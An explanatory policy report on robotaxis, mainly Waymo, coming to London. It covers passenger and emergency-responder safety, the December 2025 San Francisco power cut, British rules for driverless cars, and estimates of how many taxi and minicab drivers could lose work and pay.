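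Waymo passengers can call support staff from the car at any hour, or send a message if they can't speak aloud. They can also ask the car to pull over. Staff can talk to passengers, look through the cabin cameras and call the emergency services, but they can't restrain an attacker or give first aid.

All of this works best for a passenger who can ask for help. Suppose a passenger has a stroke five minutes into a 25-minute ride and can't reach the screen. If nobody checks the cameras until the passenger fails to get out, 20 minutes will have passed. A human driver might not notice immediately either, but would have a much better chance of doing so.

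The committee said it "did not hear convincing proposals" for passengers facing assault, a medical emergency or coercion. This is a reasonable judgement given what Waymo has made public. The company promises 24-hour support in London but gives no figures for how quickly staff answer or how often they check a cabin when no one has called.

Passengers can also be at risk from people outside the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who was left helpless inside a Waymo while vandals attacked it. A human driver might have reversed or edged through the crowd. Waymo's car is designed not to drive at people, so anyone can block it by standing in front of it, and its remote staff can't drive it away. Programming the car to push forward more readily would help a passenger in that situation, but could endanger innocent pedestrians.

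### Who is watching the cabin?

Software could monitor the cabin continuously and alert staff if somebody shouted or slumped in their seat. It would have to be very accurate, because at Waymo's current number of trips, a false alarm on one trip in a hundred would produce 5,000 alerts a week, or about 30 an hour. Staff would also be looking in on thousands of passengers who did not need help.

Constant monitoring would mean much more surveillance than most taxi passengers are used to. Waymo's cabin microphones normally come on only during a call to support, which protects private conversations but means they can't pick up a cry for help at other times. British data protection law requires a company to tell people that it is filming them and why, to keep the footage no longer than necessary, and usually to give passengers a copy if they ask, but it doesn't specify how closely staff should watch.

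The police could also want the recordings. Waymo says it uses footage from outside its London test cars only to develop and check its driving technology, but a company must still comply with a court order for footage. The Department for Transport says police have the same powers over data from driverless pilot cars as over data from any other vehicle, and warns officers that the pilot cars' data may contain more personal information.

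The plans for vetting staff also have a gap. About 90% of respondents to a government consultation wanted safety drivers and passenger assistants to undergo the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. The department is looking for ways to vet employees who deal with customers and work "in the same space as passengers". That description wouldn't cover remote staff who can see into a cabin, possibly from another country.

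### How crews stop or move an empty car

The car's microphones and cameras can detect sirens, flashing lights and hand signals, but Waymo's November recall over responses to police officers directing traffic showed that the cars don't always follow instructions.

When a Waymo is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters usually try hand signals first. If the car doesn't respond, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't get it to move, the company can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes a member of the crew away from the emergency.

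KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, at the start of March 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency responses.

### The San Francisco power cut

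On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights failed across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

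The fullest account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state regulator.

| Measure, 20 December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11pm | 829 |
| Stoppages of more than two minutes | 1,593 |
| Stoppages that ended when the car drove on | 96% |
| Incidents involving self-driving cars reported to the city, 2pm to midnight | 42 |
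| Incidents reported the previous Saturday | 6 |
| Emergency dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline | 31 |
| Longest call | 53 minutes |

Waymo's robotaxis stalled for more than two minutes on over 1,500 occasions, an average of about twice per car. Press reports mistook this figure for the number of cars that stalled. In about 64 of the stoppages, or 4%, somebody had to collect or move the car. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had done this 62 times and first responders twice. The city's records show that first responders moved a car in at least four incidents, so Waymo's count may be too low.

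The fire service identified three emergencies that Waymo's cars had affected. The first crew to reach the substation had to spend time moving a Waymo so that other vehicles could get in. An ambulance sent out at 5.14pm met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At a building fire, a Waymo completely blocked a street that another crew needed. At 5.32pm the city had sent companies a message to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

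Waymo suspended its service at 5.55pm, but most of the reports came between 6pm and 8pm. Cancelling trips doesn't clear the road, since each car still has to get somewhere safe. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, some of the cars were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system deals with each car separately.

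Most of the extra emergency calls that day had nothing to do with self-driving cars, and city officials couldn't always separate the delays the cars caused from those caused by the power cut. They also thought they had missed many incidents because staff were busy. Waymo had kept the location and length of individual stoppages confidential, so the city couldn't check them against its own records.

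Waymo should have known that its hotline could fail. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted.

### Did Waymo fix it?

After the power cut, Waymo updated its software to give the cars information about outages, so they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also revised its emergency procedures and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised but wouldn't say how many staff it had added. It also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, a step that might have kept cars away from the building fire.

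California had already passed a law requiring companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. The longest call in December took more than 50 minutes.

On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026)). No one was injured. The outage update couldn't have prevented this, because the cause was a traffic jam.

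Waymo was better prepared for a storm on 18 November. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11am, although two cars still stopped on flooded streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Removing cars early is probably the most reliable precaution, but it only works when the company knows trouble is coming, and a substation fire can't be forecast.

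Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. London has little earthquake risk, but it does have power cuts, floods and terrorist attacks. In March 2025, a substation fire in west London closed Heathrow and cut power to tens of thousands of homes.

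Waymo's American solution wouldn't transfer directly, because Britain has no four-way stop rule. Under the Highway Code, drivers should treat a junction with failed lights as an unmarked one, where nobody has priority, and proceed with great care. A car would have to base its timing on other drivers' behaviour, which is harder than taking turns at a four-way stop.

If 100 driverless cars in London did as badly as the San Francisco fleet, they would have about 190 long stoppages in a similar power cut, and staff would have to collect about eight cars. A city of London's size could manage that, unless one of those eight cars was blocking a single-lane street that an ambulance needed. If both fleets shared the same remote staff, an emergency in California could also leave cars in London waiting longer for help.

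### What Britain requires

A company applying to run driverless cars in Britain must submit an incident management plan explaining how it will detect an incident, what it will do in different situations, and how passengers and emergency crews can stay safe afterwards. The cars must respond to blue lights, sirens and hand signals, including those of staff directing traffic at roadworks.

Much of the rest is advice. The DfT expects companies to train first responders and recommends a single emergency contact who is available whenever the cars are operating or parked in a public place. It also recommends that companies explain how to disable a car, free a trapped passenger and take manual control. The DfT has not set an equivalent to California's 30-second limit, though DVSA could add one as a permit condition.

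Driverless cars don't have to carry a sign or light identifying them, but police can look up the number plate in a national database. A police officer or firefighter who takes manual control becomes liable for the car's movements until somebody else or the system takes over. Crews will therefore need to know exactly how to hand the car back, because a mistake could leave it unclear who was responsible. This is a strong reason to train them before the service opens.

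Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders worldwide but has published no figure for London. Panigrahi told City AM that the company had spent several months working with the city's emergency services. But the London Assembly Transport Committee said it had heard evidence of "disjointed interactions" between the cars and those services.

At the Harlesden cordon, officers could talk to the person driving. If the car had been empty, they would have had to use hand signals or call the company. No British police or fire crew is known to have tried either with an empty Waymo on a London street.

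## What would happen to London's taxi and minicab drivers?

A hundred driverless taxis would take less than 1% of the work of London's roughly 127,000 licensed drivers. A few thousand could take a tenth of it, mostly from minicab drivers, because Waymo's passengers would book through an app, as minicab passengers do. In American cities with robotaxis, ride-hailing drivers' trips per hour have fallen faster than elsewhere, but nobody has separated Waymo's effect from other changes there.

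### Who drives for a living?

In late July 2026, London had 111,263 licensed private hire drivers and 93,884 licensed minicabs (TaxiPoint, *HUGE RISE*, 2026). In early May, it had 15,938 black-cab drivers, almost 9,000 fewer than ten years earlier (TaxiPoint, *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?*, 2026). Some accounts put the number of minicabs at about 130,000, which is closer to the combined number of private hire and black-cab drivers.

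Black-cab drivers were leaving the trade long before any robotaxi arrived. TfL (2025) counted 22,409 of them in March 2020, and their number has fallen 29% since then. The number of private hire drivers fell during the pandemic but has since recovered. As a result, minicab drivers share the available bookings among more people, and TaxiPoint reported that they complain of longer waits between jobs.

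Black-cab drivers are self-employed. They buy or rent an expensive purpose-built cab and usually spend years learning London's streets for the exam known as the Knowledge. Minicab drivers' status varies. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category between employee and self-employed, and Uber began guaranteeing them the minimum wage, holiday pay and a pension. But Uber applied the wage guarantee only from when a driver accepted a trip. Such a guarantee gives drivers little protection if robotaxis mainly lengthen the wait between trips.

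There is no official figure for what London's drivers earn. TfL's licensing statistics don't cover pay, and the government's main earnings survey leaves out the self-employed. In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied British Uber drivers' own records. They found that average pay had dropped from about £22 an hour to £19 since Uber changed its pricing in 2023. Those figures are adjusted for inflation but don't deduct the cost of the car.

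Drivers' costs are likely to rise. TfL's *Transport for London sets out ambition for all new private hire vehicles* (2026) proposes that newly licensed minicabs should be fully electric from July 2028, with two more years for wheelchair-accessible ones. It also proposes that no minicab should stay licensed past the age of ten. TfL has also changed its licence fees for the first time since 2017 (*Taxi and private hire licence fees*, 2026).

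### How much work would robotaxis take?

Waymo provides about 500,000 rides a week in America with just over 3,000 cars, according to the London Assembly, which is roughly 24 rides per car per day. At the same rate, 100 cars in London would provide 2,400 rides a day.

The number of rides taxis and minicabs provide now is harder to estimate. If roughly 60% of the 127,000 drivers work on a given day and each completes about eight trips, they provide about 600,000 trips a day. Waymo's 2,400 would equal 0.4% of that.

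The fleet $N$ needed to replace a share $s$ of those trips is

$$N=\frac{sT}{rd}$$

where $T$ is the number of taxi and minicab trips a day, $r$ is the number of rides each robotaxi provides a day, and $d$ is the share of those rides that would otherwise have been in a taxi or minicab. To replace a tenth of 600,000 trips, London would need the following fleets:

| Rides per robotaxi per day | If every ride replaces a taxi or minicab trip | If half do |
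|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,500 cars | 5,000 cars |
| 16 | 3,750 cars | 7,500 cars |

Waymo would have achieved the lower rate if it had still been providing 500,000 rides a week with the 4,488 cars it recalled in November. If London's total is only 300,000 trips a day, all four fleets would be half as large.

On these assumptions, 100 robotaxis would matter less to drivers than the ordinary growth in driver numbers. In the July week that TaxiPoint described, the number of private hire drivers rose by 595. If 60% of them were working and each made the same eight trips a day, they would handle about 2,900 trips a day. Uber and Wayve's 15 supervised cars matter even less, because each has a licensed driver in it.

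A fleet of 2,500 driverless cars would be hard to detect in London's traffic figures, but taxi and minicab drivers would notice if a tenth of their trips disappeared.

### How much of the American market has Waymo taken?

YipitData, a market research company, estimates that Waymo took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16% in Phoenix. Its share in Phoenix had recently been as high as 19% (Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). The older estimate of about a quarter of San Francisco's rides probably covers a smaller area.

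Waymo's share can grow quickly. It reached 15% in Los Angeles about 19 months after the service opened to everybody there in November 2024. Across Uber's whole business, though, robotaxis still account for less than 0.5% of trips, according to *Weekly Roundup*, The Rideshare Guy's newsletter for drivers.

Market share doesn't show how much work drivers have lost, because some of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven or stayed at home. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tried to measure this using emailed receipts from established Uber customers in the same three areas. It compared 268 people who started using Waymo in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who had never used it.

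Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among the Waymo customers and by 13.2% among the others. The Waymo customers' total rides, including Lyft and Waymo, rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person. They appear to have added Waymo rides without giving up many Uber rides.

The comparison has a serious weakness. People may try Waymo because they have started going out more. Without Waymo, their Uber trips might have risen instead of falling, which would mean Waymo did take work from Uber's drivers. YipitData presents the result as an association and warns that these early customers were unusually heavy Uber users, so later customers may behave differently.

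### What happened to drivers' pay?

Most of the evidence on pay comes from Gridwise, whose app helps American drivers track their trips and earnings. It has compared robotaxi cities with the rest of the country several times, and the results have changed.

In Gridwise's 2025 data, drivers' hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% in a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, but rose by 1% in places without robotaxis (The Rideshare Guy). Over the two years to the end of 2025, trips per hour fell by 5.3% in those four cities and Atlanta, compared with 2.6% nationwide (Gridwise Analytics, 2026). In Los Angeles, they fell by nearly 10%.

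Quartz also reported that drivers were earning slightly more per ride but completing fewer rides. For example, a driver who made two trips an hour at $12 each would earn $24 an hour. If trips fell by 10% and pay per trip rose by 4%, the driver would earn about $22.50 an hour, or 6% less, and would have to work longer to earn the same amount.

The newest figures are better for some drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that in San Francisco, between spring 2024 and spring 2026, the share of the fare that Uber and Lyft kept fell from 19.0% to 10.2%, the typical fare stayed at $16.95, and drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16%. Uber and Lyft may have given up some of their income to compete with Waymo without losing drivers. The 16% is not an hourly figure, so drivers may also have worked longer hours.

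It is hard to credit or blame Waymo for all this, because its market share is about the same in Los Angeles as in San Francisco, yet the companies' share of the fare fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports, from Gridwise data, that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta says the robotaxis are lowering pay.

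Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes. Los Angeles, for example, had major wildfires in January 2025. The comparison also covers only five cities, which Waymo chose partly because they were good markets. A convincing study would follow drivers just inside and just outside Waymo's service area as its boundary moved. It would need data on drivers' trips, hours and net pay for the same areas, but Darth Sahara noted that public data don't combine these.

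There is less evidence on the number of drivers. According to official data, employment at San Francisco's taxi and limousine firms grew by 7% in 2024, and total pay by 14%, while Waymo was expanding. This suggests there was no sudden collapse in employment, but the figures leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are self-employed.

### Could a robotaxi undercut a minicab?

Waymo still charges more than Uber and Lyft. Its average Bay Area ride cost $19.69, against $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to data from the price-comparison app Obi, though the gap has been narrowing (The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*). Many passengers evidently pay more for a car without a driver. Waymo's fares are a poor guide to its costs, since the Alphabet division that contains it still loses far more than it earns. The company has not announced fares for London.

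Robotaxis will take much more of the market if they become cheaper than minicabs, and removing the driver could save a lot. If a London minicab averages 12 mph and has a passenger for two-thirds of its mileage, it covers eight paid miles an hour. Even at the minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, the driver's time costs about £1.60 for each of those miles.

A robotaxi needs a more expensive car, but the extra cost is only a small part of the saving from not having a driver. If a car and its equipment cost £100,000 and last 350,000 miles, they cost about 29p per mile driven. With 41% of miles driven empty, as in California, that becomes 48p per paying mile. The driver's own car might cost 25p per paying mile on the same basis. Removing the driver would then leave nearly £1.40 a mile for remote staff, depots, cleaning, repairs, maps and profit.

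Human-driven rides in the United States cost a median of $3.25 a mile. Quartz cites a projection that robotaxis will eventually be more than 60% cheaper, which would mean less than $1.30 a mile. To make a profit at scale, they may need to get down to about $1 (The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips*). If that means $1 for each mile with a passenger, and the cars run empty as often as they do in California, the company can spend only 59 cents on each mile driven.

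Cheaper self-driving cars won't necessarily lead to cheaper rides, according to one study described in UCLA Anderson Review. In another study it describes, adding self-driving cars to a ride-hailing fleet could benefit drivers, depending on how the company shares out bookings. If Waymo kept its prices close to Uber's and kept the savings as profit, it would win customers more slowly.

Under Uber's present model, drivers bring their own cars and go home when business is slow, while a robotaxi company pays for its cars whether or not anybody is riding in them. This may partly explain why companies like Uber are still more profitable and adaptable, as Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) found. A robotaxi company that wanted to keep its cars busy would buy fewer than it needed for Saturday nights and leave the extra trips to human drivers.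 Drivers would keep some work, but they would find it harder to earn a full week's living.

S&P Global expects robotaxis to handle about 10% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 and to match human drivers' share around 2041. Three American cities are already past 10%, so the national average is a poor guide to any one city. London's drivers could face that level of competition within two years of launch if TfL and the government allowed a large fleet.

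### Where do the 38,000 jobs come from?

The Department for Transport's *Driving Innovation* (2025) says that self-driving vehicles could create 38,000 jobs and add £42 billion to the British economy by 2035. The department gave no source or method for these figures and did not mention jobs that might disappear. It also described the £42 billion both as an addition to the economy and as the value of the industry. These amounts differ because an industry's sales include what it buys from other businesses, and people who spend money on robotaxis spend less elsewhere.

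The previous government was already using these numbers in 2022, before the pilot scheme. They appear to come from a market forecast by Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre that receives government funding. The forecast covered making and selling self-driving vehicles of all kinds, including private cars and vans, and the technology inside them, so it is a poor guide to how many people a London taxi service would employ.

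Wolmar dismissed the source as "some hapless consultancy report" and found the claim odd when thousands of drivers would surely lose their jobs. The claim could still be true as a count of new jobs, since a successful Wayve, for example, would employ engineers in London even if minicab drivers lost work. But ministers would have to subtract the lost jobs before presenting it as the overall effect on employment.

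Job losses could be large. England had 417,300 taxi and private hire driver licences in April 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026). Some drivers hold more than one licence and many work part-time, so this isn't a count of full-time jobs. But if robotaxis replaced the work behind 9% of those licences, about as many people would lose work as are forecast to gain it.

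The Regulatory Policy Committee, the government's regulatory watchdog, has not endorsed the jobs figure. According to its *RPC opinion* (2026), the "green" rating it gave in June 2025 applied to the evidence for having a permit scheme. The department later published a full impact assessment, dated April 2026, which it did not have to resubmit for independent scrutiny.

### What are the new jobs?

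A robotaxi fleet needs people to clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars, and others to advise the cars remotely and talk to passengers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research finding that robotaxi services move work into different roles instead of eliminating it. Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that some former Lyft drivers in America now clean and service Waymo's cars.

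Remote assistance and depot work would provide far fewer jobs than driving does. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for 3,000 cars, so 2,500 cars in London would need about 58 at any time. Covering those posts day and night would take roughly 260 people, and Waymo might employ half of them abroad. The depots would add about 830 jobs if they employed one person for every three cars.

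That makes about 1,100 jobs in all. The same fleet could take a tenth of London's taxi and minicab work, the equivalent of 12,700 licensed drivers. To replace that many jobs, Waymo would need about five workers per car, and it would then save nothing by removing the driver. Waymo's promise of hundreds of British jobs fits this estimate, but it includes test drivers, and Waymo won't need as many of them after testing ends.

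The new jobs also suit different people. A depot job may offer a steady wage and employment rights that many minicab drivers don't have. But it comes with shifts, and many people drive minicabs because they can choose their own hours.

Some driving work should last longer because it involves more than driving. Leah Kaplan, who worked on a George Washington University study of what drivers do besides driving, said it was "easy to forget about all the other pieces" (GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025)). Disabled passengers who need help getting into the car will still need a driver. Black-cab drivers are better placed than minicab drivers to keep this work because all black cabs are wheelchair accessible.

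### What do the drivers want?

Drivers' representatives met the Transport Committee on 19 June 2026. Five days later, when Waymo and Wayve gave evidence, people in the public gallery repeatedly shouted at their representatives. Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles* reported that after the fifth interruption the chair, Caroline Russell, told the gallery they were using up time that members needed to put drivers' concerns to the companies.

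Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, said afterwards that the drivers felt "cut out of this conversation". Baker spoke of hundreds of thousands of jobs, which is about right for the whole country but not for London. The newspaper quoted replies from Waymo's Ben Loewenstein and Wayve's Sarah Gates about safety and regulation, which didn't answer the protest. Waymo had earlier called its fleet "a drop in the bucket", which is fair for 100 cars, but drivers are worried about later expansion.

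Unions disagree about what to ask for. The IWGB wants driverless taxis refused outright, while the GMB seems to expect them to come eventually. GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'* asks the DfT and TfL to start planning retraining and new work for drivers before the cars arrive. Refusal would protect drivers better while it lasted, but it depends on who is mayor and on the government keeping TfL's veto in place.

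The black-cab trade has more immediate problems. In GB News' *London's iconic black cab industry could be 'on brink of collapse'*, the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association and Freenow warn that promised support has not materialised and that numbers will keep falling. Freenow is also testing Baidu's robotaxis in Brent, so it has interests on both sides.

The Mayor, Sadiq Khan, has been sympathetic but vague. In December 2025 he promised to work with the industry and unions, but said there was no real evidence yet of how automated services would affect taxi use in London (Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*). In June 2026 he called drivers' future a "huge question". Later that year, according to TaxiPoint, he said the scale and timing of any effect were uncertain and pointed to TfL's action plan for the two trades. One of the plan's main aims is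 to stop the fall in the number of black-cab drivers, which does little for minicab drivers, who have more to lose from robotaxis.

### Who would pay for a fair transition?

In its October report, the London Assembly Transport Committee described private hire drivers as "desperately worried" and said TfL should seek a fair, funded transition for them. Baker has also asked for the Mayor's AI taskforce, or a similar group, to assess the risk to drivers' jobs and plan safeguards (Highways News' *Robotaxis*).

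A levy on robotaxi rides could raise money for drivers. If robotaxis provided 60,000 rides a day, £1 a ride would raise about £22 million a year, or £1,700 for each of the 12,700 drivers whose work they might replace. That could pay for a training course but would not replace lost earnings for long. TfL doesn't issue the permits, so it couldn't attach a levy to them, but it could encourage companies to offer one in their applications.

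Controlling the pace of robotaxi growth might help drivers more than compensating them. In the July week when TfL granted 701 new private hire licences, the total rose by 595, which means about 106 drivers left. If that many left every week and nobody replaced them, the workforce would shrink by a tenth in about two years without anyone being forced out. The committee's proposed fleet limits would let TfL match robotaxi growth to the rate at which drivers leave. But TfL has no power to limit the number of new minicab drivers, so more could keep joining while the work shrank.

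New drivers may be the most exposed. Under TfL's proposal, anyone licensing a new minicab in the second half of 2028 would have to buy or rent an electric one. The Automated Vehicles Act should be fully in force by then, and a driver who bought the car with a five-year loan could still be paying for it in 2033.
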